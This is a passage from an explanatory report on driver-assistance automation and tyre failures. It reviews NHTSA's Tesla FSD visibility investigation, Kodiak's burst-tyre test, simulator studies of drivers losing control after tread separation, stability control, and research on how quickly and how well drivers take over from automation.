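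NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the opening document for that analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

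Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes and would probably not have helped in the other six. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about both the original and updated software.

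NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and disengagement. A driver would need the same figures to judge how much to rely on the alert.

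The letter mentions a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons for the change and any tests of how it affected drivers. A driver watching the road through fog could easily miss a silent yellow message, but drivers might learn to ignore a red one that chimes often. Any studies Tesla did should help show which problem was worse.

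NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced false braking, or phantom braking, in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Making the software less likely to brake for shadows may also make it slower to react to a car half hidden by glare.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. An October overview by Digital Trends (2026) describes the investigation but reports no resulting recall. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not yet concluded that a defect exists. The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and nobody has published how often drivers used FSD safely in the same conditions.

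Still, the evidence is strong enough that a driver should treat the absence of an alert in fog or low sun as only a weak sign that the cameras can see. The driver's own view is a better guide. A driver who is struggling to see the vehicle ahead would be unwise to assume that the cameras can see it any better.

### Designs that shut down and designs that keep going

When a system detects a fault in itself, its response depends on a choice engineers made before the trip. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) reviews the terms engineers use for these choices and finds that their meanings often overlap.

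Most of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues reviewed describe three broad approaches. A fail-operational system keeps working with no loss of performance. A fail-degraded system keeps working with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. A fail-safe system moves to a defined safe state. Engineers also call a system fail-silent if it stops producing output after a failure, usually by shutting down.

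A simple Level 2 lane-centring system can be fail-silent because a driver is supposed to be ready to steer. This makes it cheaper, since a system that keeps working after its computer or steering motor fails needs a full or partial backup for that part. At Level 4 the manufacturer can't count on a driver, so some part of the system has to keep steering until the car has stopped.

Whether the automation can safely shut down depends on what else is happening. Stolte and colleagues cite work on real-time computing that treats a safe state as a condition of the thing being controlled, rather than of the computer controlling it. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's view that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. A lane-centring computer that has switched itself off can do no more harm, but the car it was steering may still be travelling at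 110 km/h with a soft tyre and a driver looking at the navigation screen.

Shutting down therefore suits many automation faults better than it suits a soft tyre. Staying on helps with the tyre, but automation that keeps steering along the wrong line is more dangerous than automation that shuts down. Staying on can also mask a fault for longer, so that it is worse by the time the driver notices.

For a slow vehicle fault, a fail-degraded design that keeps steering, alerts the driver and gradually reduces speed seems the best of these options. It gives the driver time to prepare while the situation becomes easier to handle. But it depends on the system being able to distinguish a tyre fault from a fault in its own camera. If it can't, it may respond wrongly to either.

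### Tests of automation with a burst tyre

Some engineers have built automation to control a vehicle after a tyre bursts. Kodiak Robotics, a US company developing self-driving trucks, tested its system on a lorry in 2022. Each front wheel on such a lorry has a single tyre that carries weight and steers, so losing one is much more serious than losing one of the paired tyres further back.

*Tire blowouts*, Wendel's account on Kodiak's website, describes about a year of preparation. The engineers first measured how well the system steered at low tyre pressures and adjusted its software accordingly. They then had it drive with a completely flat tyre flopping off the rim. For the final test, they fixed a spike to a metal plate on a test track, and the system drove a tractor and trailer over it.

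The left front tyre deflated immediately. Wendel reports that the truck stayed less than 6 inches (15 cm) from the centre of its lane and stopped 3.1 inches (8 cm) off centre. Kodiak replaced the tyre and repeated the test several times, but Wendel does not give the exact number of runs or the result of each run.

Kodiak told the trade magazine HDT that the truck was traveling at about 35 mph (56 km/h). The test took place at a proving ground in Texas, and the person in the driver's seat kept their hands off the wheel. The system detected the burst, switched on the hazard lights and stopped the truck in its lane. On a public road, according to Kodiak, the truck would normally have pulled over. Kodiak had tested a burst at 65 mph (105 km/h) only in simulation, and told HDT that the simulated truck stayed in its lane.

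A truck at 65 mph has nearly three and a half times the kinetic energy of the same truck at 35 mph, so the simulation covers the more demanding and more relevant case. Kodiak also chose where the tyre would burst and had a commercial interest in publishing a good result. The test is now almost four years old. It still shows that software can keep a heavy vehicle in its lane after a front tyre bursts at moderate speed on a closed track.

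Kodiak's test is weaker evidence about the car in the motorway scene, because Kodiak's engineers had prepared their software for flat tyres. An ordinary lane-centring system may assume that the car responds to steering as it did when new, but after a tyre bursts, the same steering angle produces a different turn. Kodiak's system compensated with an entirely different angle, and a Level 2 system with a tight torque limit might be unable to do so.

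In *A Novel Trust-Based Shared Steering Control for Automated Vehicles with Tire Blowout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) expect the normal path-following software of a Level 2 or Level 3 car to perform worse after a tyre bursts, so that it needs help from the driver. But they also expect a panicked driver to steer too far or the wrong way.

Their controller lets the driver and the automation steer at the same time. It continuously assesses the driver's steering and its results to calculate how far to trust the driver. It adjusts the driver's share of control accordingly, so the automation's share grows if the driver steers badly.

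Li and colleagues tested the controller in simulation, using the engineering programs Simulink and CarSim. It improved the simulated car's stability after a blow-out, even when the simulated driver made faulty and excessive steering inputs. The results depend on how well the models represent a real blow-out and a panicking driver.

If a controller can discount the driver's steering, taking over also no longer guarantees full control. At Level 2, the driver's ability to take control immediately is the main protection against automation that is steering the wrong way. The controller would therefore have to identify correctly whether the driver or the automation is making the mistake. After a burst tyre it may often do so, because people do overcorrect. But if it treats a sensible swerve as panic, or discounts the driver's steering when its own camera is misreading the lane, it will weaken the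 driver's control when the driver most needs it.

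## How well drivers control a failing car by hand

Taking over helps only if the driver can then control the damaged car. Few drivers have had a tyre fail at motorway speed, so years of safe driving are a poor guide to how well they would cope.

In *Investigation of Driver Reactions to Tread Separation Scenarios*, Ranney, Heydinger and colleagues (2003) put 108 ordinary drivers through a simulated tread separation without telling them it was coming. In a tread separation, the tread and outer steel belt peel off the tyre. NHTSA sponsored the study after Firestone tyres had repeatedly failed this way on Ford Explorers. The simulated tyre kept its air, so it would not have set off a pressure warning, but it ran on bare steel cord, which grips the road much less than rubber does.

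The researchers chose a rear tyre because the rear tyres stop the tail of the car from swinging round. Theory predicts that losing the tread of a rear tyre on a straight road is more dangerous than losing the tread of a front tyre.

### A tyre failure without warning

The experiment used the National Advanced Driving Simulator at the University of Iowa. The simulator is a dome about seven metres across, on a platform that can slide 20 metres in each direction. Drivers sat in the cab of a Jeep Cherokee. When the tyre failed, speakers behind them played a recording of a real tread tearing off, and the cab shook for about four seconds.

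The drivers thought they were there to judge how realistic the simulator was. After about ten minutes, while they were driving at 75 mph (121 km/h) on a straight motorway in light traffic, a rear tyre lost its tread. If the driver had not reacted within 15 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat explained what had happened and asked them to drive as they normally would in that situation.

The experimenter then revealed the purpose of the study and said that a tyre would fail on the next drive too. Half the drivers also received instructions to keep going straight, brake gradually, then pull off the road.

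Ranney and colleagues counted a loss of control whenever the car rotated faster than 15 degrees per second, even for a moment. This measure matched what they saw on video in 214 of the 216 trials. A loss of control doesn't mean that the car hit anything.

### Why a normal turn of the wheel can spin the car

Nearly every car has some understeer in ordinary driving, a milder property than the skid of the same name. A car understeers if, as it slowly speeds up around a large circle, the driver has to keep turning the wheel further to stay on the circle. If the wheel can stay where it is, the steering is neutral, and if the driver has to turn it back, the car oversteers.

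For a steady bend, the angle of the front wheels in degrees is approximately:

*δ* = 57.3 × *L*/*R* + *K* × *a*

*L* is the distance between the axles, *R* is the radius of the bend, and *a* is the sideways acceleration in g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). The first term is the angle that the geometry of the bend requires. *K*, the understeer gradient, is the extra angle the car needs for each g of sideways acceleration.

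Ranney and colleagues programmed three versions of a sport utility vehicle, with understeer gradients of 4.7, 3.4 and 2.4 degrees per g. A failed rear tyre lowered each gradient by about 3.5, so Vehicle 1 still understeered slightly, Vehicle 2 became almost neutral, and Vehicle 3 oversteered.

By a rough calculation, a car with 2.6 metres between its axles needs about 2.0 degrees of front-wheel angle per g of cornering acceleration at 60 mph (97 km/h) from geometry alone. With four good tyres, Vehicle 3 needs another 2.4 degrees, for a total of 4.4. After the failure it needs only 0.8, so the driver's usual movement of the steering wheel produces about five times as much cornering. In Vehicle 1 it produces about twice as much. The formula applies only to gentle turns and is less accurate with a damaged tyre.

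A failed tyre also leaves the car with less grip for cornering. In a separate computer simulation, Ranney and colleagues held each vehicle at a steady speed with a failed left rear tyre and slowly turned the steering wheel to the right until the vehicle began to spin. At 60 mph, Vehicle 1 began to spin at 26 degrees of steering, Vehicle 2 at 20, and Vehicle 3 at only 15. On a steering wheel 37 cm across, 15 degrees moves the driver's hands about 5 cm. A driver heading for the hard shoulder could easily turn the wheel that far, and with four good tyres the car would have reached the shoulder without spinning.

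| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understeer gradient with four good tyres (degrees per g) | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Gradient after the left rear tyre fails | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Steering-wheel limit at 60 mph | 26° | 20° | 15° |
| Surprised drivers who lost control | 6 of 36 (17%) | 18 of 36 (50%) | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| Forewarned drivers who lost control | 1 of 36 (3%) | 7 of 36 (19%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |

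When Ranney and colleagues ran Vehicles 2 and 3 at 75 mph with cruise control on and nobody correcting the steering, the vehicles could start to turn by themselves because the good driven tyre pushed harder than the damaged one. This is a reason not to let adaptive cruise control hold the car's speed after a rear tyre fails.

### What the drivers did

Drivers lost control in 59 of 108 trials (55%) when a tyre failed unexpectedly. The same drivers lost control in 22 of 108 trials (20%) when they knew a tyre would fail.

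Of the 108 surprised drivers, 71 (about two-thirds) steered first, and 47 of those (66%) lost control. The other 37 neither steered nor braked until the experimenter told them about the tyre. Then 24 of them steered, of whom 11 lost control, and 13 braked, of whom only one lost control.

By contrast, 63 of the forewarned drivers (58%) braked first, and 59 of those (94%) came to a controlled stop. Of the 28 who steered first, half lost control. The difference was greatest in Vehicle 3, where 9 of the 13 who steered first lost control, compared with 1 of the 18 who braked first.

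Drivers weren't randomly assigned to brake or steer, so the more capable ones may have been more likely to brake. But speed is a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on skill. Drivers who lost control averaged 73.4 mph when they first steered, while those who kept control averaged 60.1 mph. Taking the same bend at the lower speed requires about a third less sideways grip.

The surprised drivers usually had time to slow down. Drivers whose first response was to steer did so after 5.8 seconds on average, and many then kept their foot on the accelerator for another 10 to 15 seconds. Drivers who lost control did so an average of 7.9 seconds after they first steered in Vehicle 3, and 17.2 seconds after in Vehicle 1. In all but one of the trials in which the car became unstable, the driver had already steered. This suggests that the steering set off most of the spins, although drivers may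 sometimes have been responding to a wobble too small to meet the researchers' threshold.

The instructions made no measurable difference to how many drivers lost control. Eleven of the 54 drivers who received them lost control, as did 10 of the 54 who did not. Instructed drivers waited 1.9 seconds longer before steering, so they seem to have listened. But drivers in both groups had just been through one failure, and more than half had lost control in it, which may have taught them as much as the instructions could. The fall in loss of control from 55% to 20% also can't be attributed to forewarning alone, because the forewarned drive always came second and some of the improvement may come from practice.

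Among surprised drivers, 69% of those aged 55 to 65 lost control, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 25. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared when drivers knew the failure was coming. Drivers lost control almost as often after failures on the right (36%) as on the left (39%), although in theory a left rear failure should be worse for someone pulling over to the right, because the turn puts more weight on the damaged tyre.

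The 55% figure shouldn't be read as the chance of losing control whenever a tyre fails. Ranney and colleagues describe their tyre as a worst case, with steel cord exposed all the way round. Vehicles 2 and 3 did not represent any real model, and none of the three had anti-lock brakes. In other ways the task was easier than it would be for someone using driving automation, because these drivers were already steering by hand and knew how the car had felt a moment earlier. A driver supervising automation may respond later. The experiment had no group using lane centring, so it can't show that automation would have done better.

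### The argument that real drivers usually cope

Rucoba, Carr and colleagues (2011), in *An Analysis of Driver Reactions to Tire Failures*, reject NHTSA's conclusions. They worked at Carr Engineering in Houston, and Lee Carr had presented at a 2001 meeting between NHTSA and Ford, which had a lot at stake in the Explorer dispute. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but parts of it are strong.

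Rucoba and colleagues make their best point by comparing the simulated tyre with measurements of the same kind of tyre after its tread and outer belt had come off. In hard cornering, the simulated tyre produced only about a third of the real one's sideways force. If the measurements are right, the simulated cars lost grip much too early. The measurements were unpublished, so they are hard to check, but NHTSA's researchers had not measured their damaged tyre at all and had based it partly on published results.

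This criticism applies less to gentle steering. The drop of about 3.5 degrees per g in the understeer gradient agreed with test data from real vehicles. The simulator therefore probably reproduced fairly accurately how a damaged car responds too sharply to a small turn of the wheel, but probably made the car spin too easily.

The second objection is that the drivers had too little to feel. In a quarter of the trials, the experimenter had to tell them that a tyre had failed. Rucoba and colleagues found in their own track tests that a real failing tyre shakes the car and gets steadily louder before the tread comes off, and that drivers have to steer a little against the drag. A real driver might then have time to slow down before the handling changes. Ranney and colleagues accept that stronger signs might have prompted more drivers to react, but a driver who reacts sooner by steering at full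 speed is worse off.

The recount is the weakest part of the reanalysis. Rucoba and colleagues count drivers as having kept control if they were still driving normally when the experimenter spoke, whatever happened next. By this rule, 34 of the 36 surprised drivers of Vehicle 1 (94%) kept control, up from 30. They recount only Vehicle 1, the one closest to a real car. If the same rule is applied to all three vehicles, 47 of the 108 surprised drivers (44%) still lost control, including 30 of the 36 in Vehicle 3.

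The recount also leaves out the difficult part, when the driver eventually has to slow down or leave the road. Holding a car straight for 15 seconds on an empty stretch of lane is fairly easy, even with a ruined tyre. The four drivers whom the recount reclassifies lost control when they tried to respond.

Evidence from real roads and test tracks gives Rucoba and colleagues stronger support. The Auto Channel (2002), covering NHTSA's refusal to open an investigation into the Explorer, reports that the vast majority of tread separations, including many at highway speeds, do not end in crashes. *Steering and Handling Performance During a Full Tire Tread Belt Separation* (2011) covers track tests of 17 vehicles at highway speed, with failures at the front and the rear, in which only small corrections were necessary to keep the vehicles in their lanes. Tandy, Ault and Pascarella (2012), in *Steering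 and Handling Performance Following a Full Tire Tread Belt Separation*, found that every vehicle handled worse once the tread had gone, but drivers could steer or brake all of them to a stop.

Drivers in track tests generally know that a tyre is about to fail. In the simulator, drivers who knew this lost control less than half as often as drivers who didn't. Track tests are therefore useful for showing how well a prepared driver can control a damaged car, but they don't show how a surprised motorist will respond.

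Even prepared drivers sometimes lose control. CBS News obtained film of an Explorer test in which a professional driver barely turned the wheel, and the vehicle swerved out of control and rolled over. Lawyers suing Ford had commissioned the tests, so they had a reason to look for a dramatic result. One film can't show how often this happens, but it is evidence that careful steering isn't always enough.

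Rucoba and colleagues also argue that the loss of grip matters so much that differences between vehicle designs hardly matter. They cite crash records that show no link between a car's understeer gradient and fatal rollovers. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety Agency Won't Probe Explorer* likewise reports NHTSA's finding that the Explorer handled much like other sport utility vehicles after a tread separation. But in its investigation of the tyres, NHTSA found that a crash was far more likely when the tread came off on a sport utility vehicle than on a pickup truck. Design therefore seems to matter in some way, even if the understeer gradient is a poor way to rank real models.

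Most drivers probably keep control when a tyre sheds its tread, and fewer lose it than in the simulator. The simulator evidence on how drivers lose control is more convincing. They steer while still going fast, and the car turns much more than they expect.

### How much stability control helps

NHTSA's simulated vehicles lacked anti-lock braking hardware, which electronic stability control normally needs to work, so their drivers almost certainly had no help from stability control. Most drivers using lane centring today would have that help.

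Arndt, Arndt and Rosenfield (2009), in *Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control on Maintaining Yaw Stability*, removed the tread and outer belt from the right rear tyre of two sport utility vehicles and tested each vehicle with stability control on and off. In their main test, the steering turned one way, then the other, paused there and returned to the centre, rather as it would if a driver swerved and overcorrected. With stability control on, it took more than three times as much steering to make the vehicles spin.

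This is a large improvement, but it does not mean the car would tolerate 45 degrees, three times NHTSA's 15-degree limit. NHTSA's figure comes from a slow turn in one direction, with a different vehicle and a harsher tyre. The tyres in the track test were also fully inflated, so the result may not apply to a burst tyre.

Tandy, Tandy and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Electronic Stability Control Following a Rear Tire Tread Belt*, looked for the point at which stability control fails. Test drivers steered four cars, each with a separated rear tyre, hard enough to activate it. Some of the steering overwhelmed the system, and the researchers concluded that it won't always prevent a slide or a spin. This is compatible with the threefold improvement, because stability control can't create grip that the tyres no longer have.

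Neither experiment used surprised motorists, so they can't show how far NHTSA's 55% would fall in a modern car. Stability control is likely to reduce it substantially, because the simulator's drivers got into trouble through the kind of steering that stability control counteracts. Since stability control stays on after the driver takes over, it makes taking over less risky and is not a reason to leave the automation on.

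### Burst tyres and spoken warnings

A burst tyre gives the driver much less time than a peeling one. In *Study on Driver's Driving Behavior Depending on the Occurrence Location*, Aki, Iume and colleagues (2024) tested how 16 drivers in their twenties handled a burst at 100 km/h in a Japanese simulator with a small moving platform. When the tyre burst, the software shrank it to the size of its rim, cut its grip to a tenth and multiplied its rolling resistance by 30. The drivers had no warning and could only steer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have braked.

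When a front tyre burst, drivers quickly steered the right way. After about four seconds they were back near the middle of the lane, although they then had to make rapid corrections. When a rear tyre burst, they tended at first to steer in the direction the car was already drifting. Aki and colleagues think the car's lean confused the drivers. In this simulation, a burst left rear tyre sent the car to the right while its body tilted to the left. Drivers didn't make this mistake in an earlier version of the experiment, which used a simulator that didn't move. This supports the idea that drivers were responding to the motion they felt.

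NHTSA says that a left rear tread separation, by contrast, pulls the car to the left. The two failures differ because a burst tyre becomes a smaller wheel, while a tyre losing its tread mainly drags. A driver who feels the car pull left therefore can't be sure which side the bad tyre is on, or whether it is at the front or back.

Aki and colleagues also played sounds when the right front tyre burst. Drivers who heard a buzzer, like a lane-departure warning, steered later than those who heard nothing. A voice telling them to drive carefully, or to return to their lane, made little difference to how fast they reacted. Some drivers found the voice calming, while others said they couldn't take in an instruction just after the burst.

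These results are only suggestive, because there were only two drivers for each sound and two or three for each tyre position. The Japanese experiment also did not test the idea Ranney and colleagues thought most promising, telling the driver immediately that a tyre had failed, because the voice gave drivers that information only once they were back in their lane. A buzzer that doesn't identify the fault may well be worse than no sound, but a message naming the fault could work better, provided the driver also knows to slow down before steering.

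### Failures that leave the tyres intact

These results do not apply to a power-steering or brake failure. When power steering fails, the tyres still grip and the car still turns, but the wheel becomes heavy. The driver is more likely to steer too little than too much, at least until they realise how hard they have to pull.

Braking first worked well in NHTSA's simulator, but the brakes in those tests were sound. Brakes that have overheated or lost fluid may slow the car much less than the driver expects. If a caliper is dragging or seized, pressing the pedal can make the car pull harder to one side, and the driver has to keep it straight while slowing down.

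## How supervising automation changes a driver's response

The drivers in the simulated tyre failures were already steering by hand when the tyre failed. A driver who has been supervising lane centring may first have to take hold of the wheel, and then steer a car that no longer handles as it did when they last steered it.

### What the driver has to recover

In a hands-free Level 2 car, the driver's hands may be in their lap and their right foot on the floor. The driver can move them back to the wheel and pedals quickly, but can't correct anything until then.

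The driver may also know less about the traffic. Someone steering by hand has regular reasons to check the mirrors, but someone supervising can watch the lane ahead closely and still not know whether there is a car alongside. That is a serious gap if the car is pulling towards the next lane. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and found that drivers respond later, and swerve or brake harder, when traffic is dense or they have fewer ways to escape.

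Third, the driver loses the feel of the car. A driver who steers by hand is always learning how far the wheel has to turn and how hard they have to hold it. After 20 minutes of lane centring, that knowledge is 20 minutes old, and it will be wrong if a tyre has been losing air in the meantime. When lane centring switches off, the driver has to hold the car straight without knowing how much force that takes.

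Drivers can have their hands on the wheel and still not be driving well, partly because they need time to return to their normal control of the car. McDonald and colleagues cite evidence that this may take up to 40 seconds. At 110 km/h, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time. The driver has some control over that distance, but their steering may be rougher than usual.

### How quickly drivers respond

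Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the common thresholds for that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. Some researchers end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands reach the wheel, so two published times may not cover the same interval.

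*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times, drawn from 129 studies of Level 2 and higher automation. Liang and colleagues report that the 520 mean takeover times in that analysis averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They took over faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

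The longest takeover times probably reflect the situation more than the drivers, since a driver with a minute to spare has no reason to hurry. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers who had 3 seconds before the car reached the limit of its automation took over after 2.07 seconds on average. Those with 7 seconds took 2.98 seconds, and those with 11 took 3.47. Zhang and colleagues recommend separating drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so, which isn't possible with a single average.

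In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have been much slower than the means, and that collisions come from these outliers. Liang and colleagues also report that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. A car that allows 2.72 seconds for a takeover would therefore give a large share of its drivers too little time.

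Times from real cars are shorter. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. The averages for individual manufacturers range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Such records usually come from trained safety drivers who are watching for trouble, so 1.14 seconds is a good time for an attentive driver rather than a typical time for a motorist.

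### Quick responses and good ones

Martens and Zhang stress that the meta-analysis measured only time. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and jerks it has a shorter takeover time than one who steers smoothly after two. To judge how well the driver controlled the car, researchers have to look at measures such as how far it then strayed from the middle of the lane or how hard it cornered.

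The two measures don't always worsen together. McDonald and colleagues found that a task that leaves the hands free, such as watching a mounted screen, delays the first input only slightly or not at all. But drivers whose attention had been on such a task cornered harder, strayed further from their lane position and crashed more often.

In two simulator experiments, one with 30 participants who had been watching a video and one with 27 participants, the automation cut out without warning 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. Few drivers given 2 seconds got past the hazard safely in either experiment, but most of those given 5 or 8 seconds did. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Mok and colleagues that used the same three intervals at 72 km/h, and cite it as support for a takeover time of 5 seconds.

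Even 5 seconds may be too little at motorway speed. Liang and colleagues compared the experiments in their review and found that researchers recommended giving drivers, on average, 6 seconds more than they took to make their first input. Drivers need the extra time to work out what is happening and carry out a manoeuvre. The recommendations come from planned Level 3 handovers, in which the car can control the timing of the request, which it can't do when a tyre fails.

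Yao (2021), in *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared a sudden system failure with a planned handover. The 32 participants, aged 21 to 35, played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove at 80 km/h. Both groups heard a beep 7 seconds before the car reached fog, a fork in the route or a closed lane. The automation switched off at the beep in the sudden failure, but in the planned handover it kept driving for a while so that the driver could look up before taking control.

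Drivers whose automation had failed responded significantly faster but generally steered worse afterwards. Their braking did not differ significantly. Both groups had the same distance to the hazard, so the sudden failure probably hurried the drivers into steering before they understood the situation. This supports keeping the automation on for a moment while the driver prepares, at least when it is still steering properly. When the system failed in Yao's experiment, nothing was steering the car, so the experiment doesn't show how long to wait when the automation is steering the wrong way.

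Steering errors after a takeover tend to be larger at higher speeds. Favaro, Seewald and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles*, had 40 people take over in a simulator after the automation failed, and measured how far the car drifted from the middle of its lane on an S-shaped bend. The greatest drift was over 116% larger at the higher speed settings. Older participants did as well as younger ones or better. A motorway is straighter than an S-bend, and speed makes any bend harder to drive, even without automation. Still, a driver who can reduce the set speed before taking over is likely to have a smaller error to correct.

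Training may help too. In a later experiment, Yao taught drivers to calm down when they heard the request, look around carefully, and then take control smoothly. Afterwards, their peak steering movements were smaller and they held their position in the lane slightly better. Drivers mostly kept the benefit for a week, which is encouraging but far from showing that they would remember the training if a tyre lost pressure two years later.

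### What drivers do on real roads

Takeovers are routine for people who use driving automation, and drivers start far more of them than the systems do. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent Porsches to employees for their commutes and asked them to explain each intervention. The automation controlled only the car's speed. Seventeen drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, about once every 1.3 km, most often because they wanted a different speed from the one the car had set.

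Drivers therefore get plenty of practice at overriding an undamaged car in situations they understand, but almost none at taking over the steering of a damaged one.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Some of the cars used openpilot, an open-source driving system, and about two-thirds of the recordings show the manufacturer's own automation. Each recording is 20 seconds long and centred on the moment the automation switched off. They removed takeovers in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction, and analysed the remaining 6,206.

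In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, so a driver who means only to nudge the controls may switch the automation off and have to drive. The recordings include only cases in which the automation switched off, so they can't show how often a light touch leaves it on.

The danger often grew after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 6 seconds. They looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision came in the 5 seconds after the takeover rather than the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average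 time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

This doesn't show that taking over made things worse. Brakes need time to slow a car, and drivers presumably took over because they could see trouble developing. Wang and Zhou say that their data can't establish what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. The recordings do show that pressing the brake doesn't end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts took more than about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and that roughly a quarter were still unresolved after 5 seconds. Drivers usually braked only briefly but kept making steering corrections for several seconds.

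The recordings contain very little information about vehicle faults. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases that they had picked for small safety margins, unusual motion or a strong driver response. In 323 the car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead, and in 82 another vehicle had cut in. Only 20 showed the car swaying abnormally in its lane, and the label doesn't include the cause, which could be a soft tyre or poor lane centring, for example.

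### When nothing tells the driver to take over

Most takeover experiments begin with an alert. A silent failure gives the driver no such signal, and neither does a tyre that slowly loses air while a lane-centring system keeps the car in its lane.

McDonald and colleagues tested alerted and silent failures in a simulated Level 2 car. Their 64 participants, who had never driven an automated car, followed another vehicle at 65 mph (105 km/h) with a one-second gap. After five miles, the vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes, revealing a stationary car. Half the participants received a sound and a visual message telling them to take over, while the others received no alert. Each participant drove four times, facing an urgent and a less urgent version of each event.

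The silence made no statistically significant difference to how quickly drivers responded or how close they came to a collision. But the median response was slower in every silent condition, and the gap was largest in the less urgent events. McDonald and colleagues note that other experiments have found a clear effect.

There are good reasons to think the study understates the problem. The researchers told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the road, and they describe the result as a "best case scenario" for silent failures. They also excluded the 11 drives, out of 256, that ended in a crash, which may have removed some of the worst responses. On the other hand, they had told everyone that the car would ask for help at its limits, so drivers in the silent group were waiting for a request that never came, and most still managed without it.

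To explain when drivers brake, McDonald and colleagues used a model in which evidence of danger builds up until the driver acts:

d*A*/d*t* = *kε* − *M* + *v*

*A* is the evidence so far, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The term *ε* is the difference between how quickly the vehicle ahead appears to grow and how quickly the driver expected it to grow. The constant *k* sets how much weight the driver gives that difference, *M* is another constant that speeds or slows the build-up, and *v* is random variation. The model matched the observed spread of braking times better than a standard reaction-time curve did.

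The model covers braking for a vehicle ahead, but the same reasoning suggests why drivers respond later when automation masks a fault. While lane centring corrects for a soft tyre, the car stays where the driver expects it to be, so a driver who relies on the view through the windscreen accumulates no evidence of the fault.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested silent failures in which the car did not detect a hazard. The 48 participants, aged 23 to 42, were familiar with driving automation and had practised with one such failure beforehand. Each then faced six more on a simulated city route, with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

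In 32 of the 218 events analysed, about 15%, the driver did not take over. Drivers did worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first. The 15% rate is high for fairly young, experienced drivers who had just rehearsed the task. It can't be applied to a car that pulls to one side, though, because a driver can feel a pull but not an undetected pedestrian. The simulator also paused as soon as a driver intervened, so the experiment measured whether and when people acted, but not how well they drove afterwards.

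Some participants saw boxes projected around the objects the car had detected. These drivers reported better awareness of the situation than those with no display, and drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over. A missing box can show a driver that the camera has overlooked a pedestrian, but the boxes would not help a driver notice a problem with a tyre.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that is closer to the motorway scene. Louw and colleagues studied silent failures of lane keeping and found that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more. The ideal test for the motorway driver would make a hands-free Level 2 car steer or pull the wrong way and measure how far it moved before the driver brought it back. Neither McDonald and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tried this, but a calculation gives a rough idea of how little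 time such a driver would have.

### How much time a lane gives the driver

A car 1.85 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 0.875 metres to spare on each side. If it suddenly begins to accelerate sideways and nobody corrects it, it reaches the line in about 1.9 seconds at 0.5 m/s² and about 1.3 seconds at 1.0 m/s², by the formula from the soft-tyre example. An acceleration of 1.0 m/s² is about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, well within what a car does in an ordinary bend.

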